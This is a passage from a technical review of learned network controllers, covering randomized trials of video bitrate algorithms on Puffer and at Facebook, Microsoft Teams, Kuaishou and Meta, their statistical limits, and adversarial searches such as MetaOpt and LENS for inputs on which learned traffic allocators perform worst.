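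Viewers with Fugu also stayed 5% to 9% longer on average. The whole difference came from the 4% of sessions that lasted more than three hours, and Yan and colleagues say they don't fully understand it. The difference may be partly chance, since the 95% confidence intervals for Fugu (33.6 ± 0.9 minutes) and buffer-based control (32.1 ± 0.8) overlap. In a September 2019 draft based on 8.5 years of video, Yan and colleagues had reported a gain of 10% to 20%.

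### How Fugu chooses a chunk

Fugu's learned predictor and its classical planner work together in four steps, which they repeat for each chunk:

1. A small neural network predicts how long each version of an upcoming chunk would take to download. Its inputs are the version's size, the sizes and download times of the last eight chunks, and measurements from the transport protocol, such as the round-trip time and the number of packets in flight. Fugu has a separate network for each of the next five chunks.
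2. The prediction is a probability for each of 21 time ranges, from under 0.25 seconds to 9.75 seconds or more.
3. A planner finds the choices that maximize the expected total score over the five chunks. A chunk's score is Q − |Q − Q′| − 100 S, where Q is its picture quality, Q′ is the quality of the chunk before it, and S is the stall in seconds.
4. The server sends the first chunk of the plan, and the process starts again.

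Suppose the buffer holds 3 seconds of video, the last chunk had a quality of 16 dB, and the planner looks only one chunk ahead. A 17 dB version would probably arrive in 1 second, but has a 5% chance of taking 5 seconds, which would cause a 2-second stall. A 15 dB version would take 0.5 seconds, or 2.5 at worst, so it could not cause a stall. The expected scores are 17 − 1 − 100 × 0.05 × 2 = 6 for the 17 dB version and 15 − 1 = 14 for the 15 dB version, so Fugu sends the 15 dB version. If the planner used only the most likely download times, it would predict no stall for either version and pick the 17 dB one.

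Yan and colleagues deployed a version of Fugu on the live site that predicted a single transmission time instead of probabilities, and it stalled five times as much as the normal version. That test covered only 39 days of video, and the 2019 draft gave a range of three to nine times as much stalling, but even a threefold increase is large. A version with a linear model in place of the neural network stalled 2.5 times as much as the normal one over 448 days of video. In offline tests, a predictor that estimated the connection's speed without regard to chunk size was also much less accurate.

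### Training away from the service

Fugu's network learns from chunks that Puffer actually sent, whichever controller chose them. To find out how much this matters, Yan and colleagues trained another copy in an emulator, where real browsers fetch real video over a connection artificially limited to follow recordings of American home broadband. This copy had the same design and the same planner, but when they ran it on Puffer in early 2019, it did worse than every other controller, a performance they call "horrible".

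The emulator also poorly predicted how the other controllers would rank. In emulation, Pensieve stalled least, MPC-HM had the best picture quality, and almost every controller struck a reasonable compromise between the two measures. On Puffer, Pensieve was well behind on quality and MPC-HM stalled the most. The broadband recordings also had a clearly different range of speeds from Puffer's connections.

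In January 2020, Yan and colleagues tested a copy of Pensieve that they had trained on more representative data, the network speeds recorded in Puffer sessions. It did slightly better than the original Pensieve but significantly worse than both buffer-based control and Fugu. Pensieve was at some disadvantage because it maximizes bitrate and, unlike the other two, had no information about the picture quality of each chunk. The new copy was also still trained in a simulator.

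### Why a year of video can't settle a 20% difference

Only 4% of the streams in the main trial stalled at all, and a few of those stalled for a very long time, so chance can strongly affect a controller's measured stall rate. At a stall rate of 0.17%, a year of video (8,760 hours) contains roughly 15 hours of stalls, and a controller that stalls 20% less would have 3 fewer hours. Fifteen viewers with terrible connections who each lose 12 minutes also add up to 3 hours. A year of video on Puffer contains nearly 50,000 streams, and those fifteen viewers are assigned to controllers at random.

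With about 2.6 years of video per controller, Yan and colleagues found 95% confidence intervals of about ±15% of the stall rate. This margin shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so for one year of video it is about 15% × √2.6 = 24%. If all stalls were equally long, the roughly 1,900 stalled streams in that year would give a margin of only about 5%. Comparing two controllers combines two errors of 24%, which raises the margin on the difference to about √2 × 24% = 34%, well above a 20% improvement.

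Turning the calculation around gives the amount of video at which the margin is as small as the difference. For a difference of d percent, each controller needs about 2 × 2.6 × (15/d)² years:

| True difference in stalling | Video needed per controller |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2.9 years |
| 15% | 5.2 years |
| 10% | 11.7 years |

Even with this much data, a trial would miss a real difference of that size about half the time. Yan and colleagues give a lower estimate, about 2 years of video to distinguish two controllers that differ by 15%. The formula gives a result closer to theirs if one controller's stall rate is already known exactly.

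Earlier studies, using recorded traces or live tests lasting hours or days, had reported gains of 10% to 15% for MPC, 3.2% to 14% for a controller with a learned speed predictor, and 12% to 25% for Pensieve. With ten days of video per controller, the margin of error on the stall rate would be larger than the stall rate. The gains may still be real, since many of them are in a combined score that includes picture quality, which takes much less data to measure because every chunk supplies a value. But a short live test can't confirm that a controller stalls 10% or 15% less. A replay avoids this chance variation, but its result can be precise and still apply to the wrong set of networks.

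The same noise makes it hard for a controller to learn by trial and error on live viewers. Reinforcement learning works by changing an action slightly and detecting the effect on the score. When the score depends on rare stalls, detecting that effect would take an enormous amount of video.

### Old and fresh predictors

Fugu retrains its predictor every day on the previous 14 days of data, with more weight on recent days. Each retraining takes about six hours on a 48-core server. To test whether daily retraining was worthwhile, Yan and colleagues randomly assigned sessions to the daily version or to one of four frozen copies, trained in February, March, April and May 2019. The trial ran in August and from mid-October to the start of January 2020, and collected 10.7 years of video. The daily version showed no advantage, even over a copy almost 11 months old, and Yan and colleagues concluded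 that daily retraining "appears to be overkill".

This is good evidence against a sharp decline. But with about two years of video per version, the margin of error on a difference in stalling is more than 20%, so the trial could easily have missed a 10% decline.

A longer comparison suggests that daily retraining helps slightly. *On Sample Selection for Continual Learning* (Dietmüller, Jacob and Vanbever, 2024) compared the daily version with the frozen February copy over almost 900 days of Puffer data. Daily retraining improved picture quality by 0.17% and reduced stalling by about 4% on average. The effect varied greatly from month to month, and in some months the retrained version stalled twice as much as the frozen one. Some of that variation is probably chance.

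Dietmüller and colleagues blame the choice of training data. Fugu draws its million examples at random, so nearly all of them come from ordinary connections that the predictor already handles well. Their system, Memento, tries to keep unusual examples:

- It sorts similar examples into batches of 256 and measures how different the batches are from one another, using both the predicted and the actual download times.
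- When its memory is full, it discards batches, mostly ones that have many close neighbors. Some randomness in the choice lets it gradually discard noise too, which otherwise looks rare and would accumulate.
- It retrains only when the examples in memory cover at least 10% more new ground than those in the last training.

In a trial on Puffer from October 2022 to July 2023, video stalled for 0.20% of the time with Memento and 0.24% with the frozen February copy, a 14% reduction when calculated from the unrounded figures. Picture quality was almost the same (17.12 dB with Memento and 17.14 dB with the frozen copy). Memento retrained seven times in 292 days, including four times in the first eight days. Each controller streamed 10.8 years of video. If the data were as noisy as in 2019, the margin of error on the 14% is about 10 percentage points, so the improvement is probably real but could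 be much smaller.

The frozen copy was about four years old by the end of that trial and still only slightly behind, which suggests that a predictor feeding a classical planner degrades slowly on this site. Careless retraining may be riskier than leaving the model frozen. In an earlier deployment, a Memento variant that always discarded the most common examples eventually kept too few ordinary ones, and its average performance collapsed.

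### Why replayed recordings mislead, and how randomized data corrects them

Replaying Puffer's recordings in a simulator can reverse a comparison between controllers, because the speeds measured on small chunks tend to be lower. Recordings from a cautious controller, which picks smaller chunks, therefore make its viewers' connections look slow. When the simulator replays them for a controller that picks larger chunks, it predicts stalls that would not have happened.

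Random assignment makes it possible to measure this effect. Suppose one controller always requests small chunks and another always requests large ones, and the average recorded speeds are 2 and 3 megabits per second. Both groups have the same mix of connections, so the gap must come from the chunks. Without random assignment, it could equally mean that one controller had viewers with faster connections. If chunk size changes speed by the same factor on every connection, large chunks download 1.5 times as fast, so a session that recorded 4 megabits per second with small chunks would have reached 6 with large ones. For a 12-megabit chunk and a 2.5-second buffer, plain replay predicts a 3-second download and a half-second stall, while the corrected prediction is a 2-second download and no stall.

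CausalSim, by Alomar and colleagues, applies this idea with three neural networks, because real controllers choose among many chunk sizes and the effect isn't a single factor. The first network estimates the hidden state of the connection from the recorded speed and the chosen chunk. The second is trained to identify, from that estimate alone, which controller made the recording. This should be impossible if the estimate describes only the connection, so training adjusts the first network until the second does no better than chance. The third uses the estimate to predict what would have happened with a different choice.

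Alomar and colleagues tested CausalSim on three controllers. For each one, they left out all of its data and predicted its stall rate from the other controllers' recordings. CausalSim's errors ranged from 2% to 28%, compared with 49% to 68% for the standard simulator and 29% to 187% for a neural network trained without the correction. An error of 28% is too large to rank controllers that perform similarly, and CausalSim put two of them in the wrong order. The method also assumes that the controller's choices don't affect the hidden state of the connection, and it needs randomized data, which few services publish.

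CausalSim's most convincing result was on the live site and involved BOLA, a rule-based controller that chooses video quality from the buffer level and is common in commercial players. *Implementing BOLA-BASIC on Puffer* (Marx, Yan and Winstein, 2020) describes how hard it was to make BOLA work with SSIM. In the first version, many of the buffer levels at which BOLA would switch to higher quality were above Puffer's 15-second limit, so it never reached them. BOLA's designers suggested three changes, but after each version had streamed more than 3.5 years of video, the new one was only slightly better. Both versions stalled more than buffer-based control.

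Alomar and colleagues used CausalSim to search for better settings of the first version's two parameters, and evaluated more than 150 candidates in two days. Testing 150 candidates live, with 3 years of video each, would have taken Puffer more than seven years at its 2020 traffic. On slow connections, the original version had stalled 82% more than buffer-based control. The retuned version, described in the opening section, stalled about 30% less than buffer-based control with real viewers. The standard simulator had predicted that no setting would stall less than buffer-based control.

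### The same controller in two periods

Alomar and colleagues had hoped to check CausalSim's predicted scores directly against the deployment, but the viewers had changed in the meantime. Buffer-based control, which has nothing to retrain, had a different average picture quality in the new trial than in the old one. This is direct evidence of distribution shift on a live service. The predicted comparison between controllers carried over to the new trial better than the predicted scores did. CausalSim predicted from the old data that buffer-based control would stall 58% more than the retuned BOLA, and in the new trial it stalled 43% more.

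A modest change in who is watching can have a large effect on stalls. In the 2019 trial, connections slower than 6 megabits per second accounted for 14% of viewing time and 83% of stalls. If their share of viewing time had fallen to 7% and nothing else had changed, stalls would have dropped by about 40% for the average controller.

Hoffman, Dietmüller and colleagues (2025) report in *Into the Wild* that the frozen February 2019 copy of Fugu stalled about half as much in February 2025 as it had when it was new. They suspect survivorship bias, meaning that people whose video kept freezing stopped coming back, which left an audience with better connections. Viewers' internet access may also have improved. Either way, an operator who compared this year's stall rate with last year's would credit the controller for a change in the audience, so each trial needs its own baseline running at the same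 time.

### Reinforcement learning does better later

*Plume* (2023) reports that Gelato, a controller that chooses video chunks with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, did much better than Pensieve had in 2019. Pensieve's weak results had left the impression that reinforcement learning was a poor fit for live video. *Plume* introduces a way to decide which traces to emphasize in training, whereas earlier work drew them at random.

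Over a year on Puffer, Gelato stalled 75% less than the BOLA variant from CausalSim, 78% less than Fugu and 81% less than buffer-based control. Its picture quality was also higher, by 0.28, 0.12 and 0.15 dB respectively, but it varied more between chunks than Fugu's (0.77 dB against 0.53).

A reduction of more than three quarters is far outside the margins calculated above. This system and Memento both changed which examples the model learned from, and both had fewer stalls. This suggests that learned controllers on Puffer had been limited by too little training on rare conditions.

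### Beyond one server and one country

Puffer has one server location, at Stanford, and streams only to viewers in the United States. Yan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they didn't know whether Fugu would work as well from another location, or whether it would need retraining there.

Hoffman and colleagues ran a randomized trial between February and June 2025. They put copies of a Puffer-like server in Zurich, Ohio, São Paulo and Mumbai and paid 11,156 people in 93 countries to watch for just under three minutes each. Paid viewers don't leave when the video freezes, which avoids survivorship bias. Each session got one of four controllers at random: the February 2019 copy of Fugu, buffer-based control, or Maguro or Unagi, which were trained by reinforcement learning in simulation on Puffer traces.

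On Puffer, Maguro and Unagi performed best of the four controllers, and buffer-based control performed worst. In the new locations, Maguro and Unagi stalled 3.8 and 3.6 times as much as Fugu, and in São Paulo they stalled more than 3% of the time. Buffer-based control stalled about as much as Fugu, but its picture quality was worse. Fugu stalled 86% more in São Paulo than in Ohio, but it was still far more consistent than Maguro and Unagi, which were trained with reinforcement learning.

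The experiment is small, with 510 hours of video, only 20 of them from Mumbai. Stalls were much more common than on Puffer, which makes them easier to measure, but there is still too little data to rank controllers that perform similarly. The sessions were also short, so the first seconds, when the buffer is nearly empty, affect the results more than they would in a half-hour of television. Still, these weaknesses are unlikely to explain, on their own, a nearly fourfold gap in the opposite direction from Puffer's. The result agrees with the replay tests, in which controllers trained on one group of networks lost their lead on others.

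Some of Puffer's other features limit how far its results apply. The controller sits on the server and can read the transport protocol's measurements, which a player on a phone usually can't. The site doesn't work in Safari or on iPhones. Its server is in a university data center, while large services usually send video from machines close to the viewer. Puffer's live channels also allow a much shorter buffer than a film service can fill, which gives the controller less time to correct a mistake.

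Puffer's size also limits how small a difference its trials can detect. It averaged about 60 simultaneous streams in early 2020, when Yan and colleagues estimated that YouTube averaged more than 60 million. A trial on 1% of YouTube's traffic would gather about 68 years of video in an hour, more than Puffer streamed in its first year. At that scale, differences of a few percent in stalling become measurable.

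## Companies' own trials in production

Facebook, Microsoft and Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, have each tested learned controllers on tens of millions of sessions, calls or users. Yan and colleagues reached 63,508 people with Puffer in about a year. Because the companies' trials are so much larger, they can measure differences of 1% or less, which random variation would hide on Puffer.

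### Facebook's bitrate controller

Two of Pensieve's three authors worked with Facebook to try the same approach on a commercial service. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network in a simulator on more than 100,000 recordings from Facebook's own video sessions. They then replaced the network with a simple formula before deploying it:

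intended bitrate = a × predicted bandwidth + b × buffer level + c

The player picks the highest available bitrate below this value. Engineers can read and check three numbers, which they can't do with a neural network. In simulation, the formula's stall rate was 0.8% higher on average than that of the network it replaced, and 8.9% higher at the 95th percentile. Applying reinforcement learning directly to such a formula gave worse results than Facebook's existing controller, so the network was needed as an intermediate step.

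The live test ran for one week and covered more than 30 million sessions worldwide. Compared with Facebook's carefully tuned rule-based controller, average bitrate rose by 1.6%, stalls fell by 0.4% and people watched 0.2% longer. These gains are far smaller than the 12% to 25% Pensieve achieved in replay, though Pensieve's figure is for a combined QoE score. Mao and colleagues note that the test covered only Facebook's website, whose viewers mostly use well-connected desktops and laptops. They also acknowledge that tuning a simple rule by automated search is currently more practical than reinforcement learning for controllers that use only bandwidth and buffer level.

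### Learning from logs instead of from users

Training on the live service would avoid the errors of a simulator like Facebook's, but the model would then have to try bad actions on real users to learn to avoid them.

In *Mowgli*, Agarwal, Pan and colleagues (2024) measured how much this disrupts video calls, where mistakes show quickly because there is no long buffer. They trained a rate controller by trial and error in a testbed and compared each call with one run by Google Congestion Control, a widely used rule-based controller. During training, 62% of calls had a lower average bitrate and 43% had more freezes. A fallback returned control to the rules whenever it detected that the call was overloading the network, but by then call quality had already begun to suffer. The disruption would also recur each time a team changed the model's design. Operators of large conferencing services told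 Agarwal and colleagues that such disruption was their main reason for not using learned controllers.

The alternative is to train on logs of the controller already in use. Those logs contain good decisions that came too late. In one example, Google's controller took 3 seconds to lower its rate after the bandwidth dropped, and in another it took 40 seconds to catch up after the bandwidth rose. A learning algorithm can infer from the logged outcomes that the later rate would have been better earlier. But it may overrate choices that the logs don't contain, because there are no recorded outcomes to correct its estimates. Mowgli therefore lowers its estimate for any choice that the old controller did not make in a similar situation. On emulated and real networks, it raised average bitrate by 15% to 39% over Google's controller and reduced freezes by 60% to 100%.

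### Microsoft Teams: shadow mode, staged rollout and a two-week test

Microsoft used this method for Teams, its video-calling service. *Human-in-the-Loop Bandwidth Estimation* (Khairy, Mittag and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that estimates, every 60 milliseconds, how much bandwidth a call can use. An estimate that is too high causes freezes and garbled speech, and one that is too low makes quality worse than it needs to be. The existing estimator combined hand-written rules with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity from noisy measurements.

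Khairy and colleagues trained the network on logs of about a million real calls, which included audio and video quality scores predicted by models built on human ratings. They trained it to imitate the old estimator, but weighted each logged decision by exp(β A). Here A is how far the expected quality after the decision was above what is usual in that situation, and β sets how strongly training favors better decisions. With β at 1, a decision one point better than usual counts about 2.7 times as much as an ordinary one, and a decision one point worse about 0.4 times as much.

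Microsoft first ran the new estimator in shadow mode on a small group of users. In shadow mode, a new controller computes decisions from live inputs, but the old controller stays in charge. Engineers can compare the two and find crashes, slow responses, absurd outputs or inputs unlike the training data without affecting users. They can't learn what would have happened if the new controller had acted. If the old estimator chose 2 megabits per second and the new one would have chosen 3, engineers can't tell from the logs whether the connection could have carried 3.

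The next step was a staged rollout, in which a company uses the new controller for a small share of traffic and increases the share as long as measurements stay acceptable. This limits how many people a bad model can harm. Microsoft then ran a two-week trial that randomly assigned more than 25 million calls between the two estimators.

| Measure | Old estimator | New estimator | Relative change |
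|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that users rated poor | 1.80% | 1.60% | −11.41% |
| Video quality score (out of 5) | 4.1700 | 4.1721 | +0.05% |
| Audio quality score (out of 5) | 4.4701 | 4.4702 | +0.00% |

Khairy and colleagues named the share of poor calls as their main measure before the trial, so they did not choose it to suit the results. But the measure includes only calls that users chose to rate. The reported p-value of 0.022 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 21% for the reduction. If the groups were equal in size and the ratings independent, it also implies only about 40,000 rated calls per group, a very small share of the trial's 25 million calls.

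Video quality barely changed on average, which fits a gain concentrated in a few bad calls. In a separate test on 30 emulated networks, the new estimator beat the old one on 27 and was at most 0.008 points behind on the other three. Its biggest gains, of more than a third of a point, came on networks with heavy packet loss. The live results don't separate calls by network, so they can't confirm that the gain came mostly from a few bad calls.

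### LingXi: ten days on Kuaishou

Kuaishou has about 400 million daily users, who each watch for about two hours a day. *Towards User-level QoE* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes an initial five-day trial that ran three versions of Kuaishou's bitrate controller side by side. One version was tuned for picture quality and another for fewer stalls. The versions differed by about 0.5% in bitrate and up to 2% in stalling, but none consistently led on watch time. Jia and colleagues concluded that better average settings would bring little further gain, and that the controller should adapt to each viewer's tolerance for stalls.

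Their system, LingXi, lets a rule-based controller choose the bitrate and adjusts one of the controller's settings, β. (This β is unrelated to the one in the Teams training.) The controller picks the highest bitrate whose expected download time is less than β times the buffer. With 3 seconds of buffer and a β of 0.8, the limit is 2.4 seconds, so it can pick a chunk that should take 2 seconds. With a β of 0.5, the limit is 1.5 seconds and it has to choose a smaller chunk. After a viewer has had a couple of stalls, LingXi simulates further playback with different values of β. A neural network predicts how likely this viewer would be to leave, and LingXi keeps the value with the fewest predicted exits.

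The trial used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how much two groups change. Suppose two groups of users have these average daily watch times, in minutes, and a holiday begins on day 6:

| Period | Group that gets the new controller | Group that keeps the old one |
|---|---|---|
| Days 1–5, both on the old controller | 100.5 | 100.0 |
| Days 6–10 | 111.0 | 110.0 |
| Change | 10.5 | 10.0 |

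The first group's rise of 10.5 minutes is mostly due to the holiday. Comparing the groups only on days 6 to 10 gives a difference of 1 minute, but half of that gap existed before the new controller. Subtracting the second group's change from the first's gives an effect of 0.5 minutes. This is correct if the gap between the groups would have stayed the same without the new controller.

LingXi's trial used 8% of Kuaishou's traffic. In the first five days, the groups' watch times stayed within 0.06% of each other. In the next five, the LingXi group watched between 0.078% and 0.276% more each day than the control group. The difference-in-differences estimate of the increase is 0.146% (standard error 0.043 percentage points), or about 11 seconds per person per day. Bitrate rose by 0.1% and stall time fell by 1.3%.

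At Kuaishou's average watch time, the 30 million users in the trial would have watched about 36,000 years of video in five days, so the trial could detect such a small effect. The largest gain came on the first day, but five days are too few to tell whether the effect was fading or just varying from day to day. The two periods also covered different days of the week, so the estimate could be off if LingXi helps more on some days, such as weekends.

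### Autoscaling at Meta and elsewhere

Meta uses a learned forecast to decide how many servers each of its services needs. *Online Prediction System for Proactive Autoscaling* (Gao, Poghosyan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts demand for the next half hour. It extracts the daily pattern and the trend from the last four days of data, then uses linear regression to predict what remains. The autoscaler adds a safety margin in proportion to the model's recent errors. If the forecast is 1,000 units, the typical error is 30 and the safety factor is 2, it provides capacity for 1,060 units.

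For every prediction, the system trains a new model in less than half a second and then discards it. Gao and colleagues say this removes the need to monitor for drift. When traffic patterns change, the forecasts adjust within 1 to 1.5 hours, while the previous model, a polynomial curve, took 24 to 48 hours to refit. On recordings from nine services, the current version's average error was 6.7%, against 8.2% for the previous production version. Versions that used a neural network were less accurate.

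The new system ran in shadow mode on Meta's web service for two weeks, then took over 10%, 50% and finally all of the traffic. Gao and colleagues report that it made the service 3.6% more efficient, saving 18,000 to 19,000 servers, and estimate that it saves 118,000 servers daily across the company. They don't explain how they calculated these savings. The rollout also had no lasting comparison group, so changes in traffic or software could account for part of the gain.

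Gao and colleagues describe two problems. First, the model followed falling demand so closely in quiet periods that it sometimes removed too many servers, which risked shortages when demand came back. Meta now lets a service shrink by at most 5% per half-hour cycle, so going from 1,000 servers to 600 takes about five hours. Second, new inputs helped some services and harmed others. For example, a count of drain events improved forecasts for services that keep data between requests, but caused overfitting for services that don't, which had no such events. Constant retraining did not prevent this, since each new model used the same unsuitable input. Gao and colleagues now recommend testing every change separately on each category of service.

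Published results from other companies are harder to interpret. *STARIXNet* (Abdulaal, Aytekin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Walmart's neural-network autoscaler cut the cost of important services by 10% to 50%, a range too wide for another operator to know what to expect. A literature survey, *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), cites a forecasting autoscaler at Alibaba that cut resource costs by more than 20%. The survey covers 704 studies of scaling and resource management, but only 14.6% of those whose evidence it could classify are based on production data or deployments.

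### Why a good average can hide harm

The hypothetical video service in the opening section showed that an average can hide a rare failure. A larger trial still carries this risk unless the company also breaks down its results by type of user.

The available breakdowns for Facebook and LingXi are reassuring. On Facebook, sessions slower than 500 kilobits per second gained the most, with 5.9% higher bitrate and 2.4% fewer stalls. For LingXi, Jia and colleagues examined logs from one in a thousand users and found up to 15% less stalling on connections below 2 megabits per second and about the same stalling on faster ones. Both breakdowns are only by connection speed, so they could miss a problem limited to one country, phone model or type of network.

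*Loki* (2021), a study of a commercial real-time video service, found that occasional catastrophic events held learned controllers back, and attributed these events to the controllers' built-in exploration. The researchers merged a learned controller with a rule-based one and tested the result over 101 million sessions. At the 95th percentile, the stall rate was 26% to 44% lower than with existing rule-based and learned controllers.

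### When the two groups share a link

A randomized trial can also get the average effect wrong if the groups affect each other. Spang, Hannan and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks*, in which ten applications share a full link with a capacity of 100 units. If one application opens two connections and the others open one each, it gets about 18 units and each of the others gets about 9, so opening a second connection appears to double throughput. If all ten open two connections, each gets 10 units, the same as when they all open one.

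Spang and colleagues found the same kind of bias at Netflix when they tested a cap on video bitrate. The cap was a fixed rule, not a learned controller, but the problem applies to any program that changes how much data a service sends. They used two similar, regularly congested links and capped 95% of sessions on one and 5% on the other. Within each link, capped sessions had about 5% lower throughput than uncapped ones, so an ordinary trial would have suggested that the cap reduced throughput. But capped sessions on the mostly capped link had 12% higher throughput than uncapped sessions on the mostly uncapped link, because the cap had relieved congestion for all sessions on its link, including the uncapped ones used for comparison.

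The Teams and LingXi trials compared groups that ran at the same time, so this bias could affect them wherever both groups used the same full link. The bias is hard to estimate and could make a controller look better or worse than it is. Spang and colleagues suggest using the staged rollout as a check. If the measured gain is about the same at 10%, 50% and 90% of traffic, interference is probably small.

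### Short trials, private data and missing failures

The trials at Facebook, Microsoft and Kuaishou ran the new controller for between five days and two weeks, long enough to measure an immediate effect but not drift. Mao and colleagues trained Facebook's model only once and left regular retraining for later work. The companies' logs are private, whereas outsiders have reanalyzed Puffer's data and found effects its own team had missed. Production use also doesn't rule out bad inputs, as a later section shows for a cloud provider's virtual machine allocator.

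The hardest problem to correct for is publication bias, the tendency for successful trials to be published more often than failures. If 40 companies each test a controller that makes no real difference, about one will see a significant gain by chance at the usual 5% significance threshold, and that company is the most likely to publish a paper. Small real gains also tend to look larger in print, because trials that overestimate them are more likely to reach significance. Publication bias is a greater concern for the Teams result, which has an interval of 2% to 21%, than for LingXi's reduction in stalling, which is 12 times its standard error.

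None of these companies reports withdrawing a learned controller after launch. This is weak evidence that withdrawals are rare, because a company gains nothing by publishing a failed rollout and may reveal weaknesses in its service. The closest to a failure report is Gao and colleagues' account of the two problems at Meta, which appeared only because the system succeeded overall.

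## Searching for the inputs that hurt learned allocators most

Trials and rollouts can reveal only the failures that happen while someone is measuring. Several research tools look for failures deliberately, by searching for the input I that maximizes

gap(I) = best(I) − system(I)

Here system(I) is what the tested system achieves on input I, such as the traffic it delivers for a given traffic matrix, and best(I) is the most any solution could achieve. The gap is a regret measured against the exact optimum. The tools in this section test systems that allocate traffic, jobs or servers, while ReGuard, in the next section, tests controllers such as bitrate algorithms.

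*Finding Adversarial Inputs for Heuristics using Multi-level Optimization* (Namyar, Arzani and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example using demand pinning, a hand-written rule that Microsoft used on its WAN. To save computing time, the rule sends every demand at or below a threshold along its shortest path and uses a solver to route only the larger ones. In the example, the threshold is 50. Links of capacity 100 connect site 1 to site 2 and site 2 to site 3, and a detour from site 1 to site 3 through sites 4 and 5 has three links of capacity 50.

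| Demand | Size | Delivered with demand pinning | Delivered by the best routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 to site 3 | 50 | 50, through site 2 | 50, by the detour |
| Site 1 to site 2 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Site 2 to site 3 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 250 | 150 | 250 |

The rule delivers 40% less than the best routing because the one small demand takes up half of two busy links. The studies below usually divide the gap by the network's total link capacity, which is 350 here, so they would report a gap of 29%. The optimum can't exceed the total capacity because every unit of traffic uses at least one link, so a reported gap of 29% means the system lost at least 29% of the traffic it could have delivered.

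### White-box, gray-box and black-box search

White-box search needs a complete mathematical model of the system. MetaOpt, which Namyar and colleagues built, sets up the search as nested optimization problems. The outer problem is to find the demands, and the inner ones are to compute what demand pinning and the best routing would each deliver for those demands. Standard solvers don't accept nested problems, so MetaOpt replaces an inner problem with equations that hold only at its solution. The solver then gets a single large problem in which the demands are also unknowns.

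On a large network, MetaOpt found demands for which demand pinning carried less traffic than the optimum, a gap of 33.9% of total capacity. These inputs showed that the gap came from small demands whose shortest paths were long. When Namyar and colleagues changed the rule to pin only demands with short paths, the gap shrank by a factor of 12.5.

If the solver runs to completion, it also proves that no worse input exists within the model. But MetaOpt can handle only systems that an engineer can write as a convex optimization problem (a kind that can be solved reliably) or as a list of constraints. Teal, which repairs its neural networks' output over several rounds, fits neither form.

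Gray-box search needs access to parts of the system but no exact model of the whole. *End-to-End Performance Analysis of Learning-enabled Systems* (Namyar, Schapira and colleagues, 2024) uses gradients, which show how the result would change if each demand rose slightly. Gradients are easy to compute for neural networks because training depends on them. The search repeatedly moves the demands in the direction that makes the system perform worse. It found that a leading learned traffic-engineering pipeline could underperform the optimum by a factor of six, a much larger gap than its developers had found.

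Karimi, Kakarla and colleagues (2026), in *MetaEase*, start from the system's source code. Their tool analyzes the code to find inputs that lead the program down different branches, then starts a separate search from each. They tested it on DOTE, which they had trained on the Abilene network to 99.95% accuracy on test data. Each demand could be as large as twice the average link capacity. These are the largest gaps that each method found, as a share of total link capacity:

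| Search method | Largest gap found for DOTE |
|---|---|
| MetaEase (source code) | 73.1% |
| The 2024 gray-box analyzer | 71.8% |
| Random sampling | 63.0% |
| Simulated annealing | 61.4% |
| Hill climbing | 58.8% |

Random sampling found nearly as large a gap as the two specialized tools did. Inputs that make DOTE perform poorly are apparently easy to find when demands can take any value up to such a high limit. DOTE's training had not prepared it for these inputs, so the result mostly measures how far its good performance extends beyond its training data.

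Random sampling and hill climbing are black-box methods, which only require running the system and scoring the result. Hill climbing makes small changes to an input and keeps those that widen the gap. It often fails on hand-written rules. In an example by Karimi and colleagues with only five demands, hill climbing found no gap from any of four random starting points after 20 minutes on each. From a fifth point, which the researchers had chosen by hand, it found a gap of 398 units in five minutes. Each link in the network can carry 100 units.

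### LENS: learning how to edit a traffic matrix

Some controllers leave no alternative to black-box search. A company that calls a large language model over the internet can't inspect its weights or compute gradients. Alizadeh, Namyar and colleagues (2026), in *Blackbox Performance Analysis of LLM-based Network Control*, built LENS for this case. LENS uses reinforcement learning, so a trained policy looks for inputs on which another trained system does badly. It repeats four steps:

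1. The policy receives the current traffic matrix and raises or lowers several demands at once.
2. LENS replaces the edited matrix with the nearest one that the operator's limits allow. If no demand may exceed 80 and an edit produces 95, the demand becomes 80. If the operator allows traffic only between nearby sites, demands between distant ones become zero.
3. LENS runs the tested system and an exact solver on the new matrix. The gap between them is the policy's reward.
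4. The policy's weights change so that edits that led to larger gaps become more likely.

Unlike hill climbing, this search can reuse what it learned from one matrix on the next. But a network of 12 sites has 132 demands, and an edit that improves some of them can spoil others. LENS therefore works in stages. After each one, it scores every demand by how much the gap depends on it, using

score = current gap − average gap when that demand takes other allowed values

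Suppose the current gap is 40. LENS tries four other values for one demand and gets gaps of 10, 15, 20 and 15, which average 15. The score is 40 − 15 = 25, so LENS freezes that demand at its current value. For another demand, the four gaps are 38, 42, 41 and 39, which average 40. The score is 0, so that demand stays open to change in the next stage, which now has fewer demands to adjust. With the same search budget, this procedure found gaps 50% to 1,000% larger than reinforcement learning without freezing.

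The search is slow because each reward requires an LLM query and an exact solution. LENS can measure the gap after every second edit and reuse the last value in between. This made the search 1.5 times as fast, but the gap it found was 8% smaller. Measuring after every fourth edit made the search 2.8 times as fast and the gap 13% smaller.

Alizadeh and colleagues tested LMTE, the traffic-engineering system built around a frozen language model (here Qwen 2.5 8B), on the topology of B4, a Google WAN. They trained LMTE and Teal on the same 20,000 traffic matrices from a gravity model. They then ran LENS twice on each system, the second time capping each demand at the largest single demand in the training data and total traffic at the largest total.

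| System | Accuracy on held-out demands | Gap found without limits | Gap found within training limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMTE | over 99.5% | 57.5% | 15.4% |
| Teal | over 99.5% | 64.7% | 9.4% |

Held-out accuracy doesn't distinguish Teal from LMTE. Teal has the larger gap when demands have no limits, but LMTE does when they stay within the training limits. An operator choosing between them by worst case would first have to decide which demands to consider possible.

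The choice of search method matters as much. Within the same limits, the best ordinary black-box search found a gap of only about 5.5% for LMTE. An operator relying on that search would have underestimated the gap by a factor of almost three.

The same approach works on job scheduling. Alizadeh and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on 500,000 random examples of choosing which jobs to run on a cluster of 200 graphics processors. Each job has a throughput and needs 1 to 40 processors, and the aim is to maximize total throughput. On the test set, the model fell short of the optimum by at most 4 units of throughput. LENS found inputs where the model fell short by more than 100, even though it searched only within a set distance of some training example.

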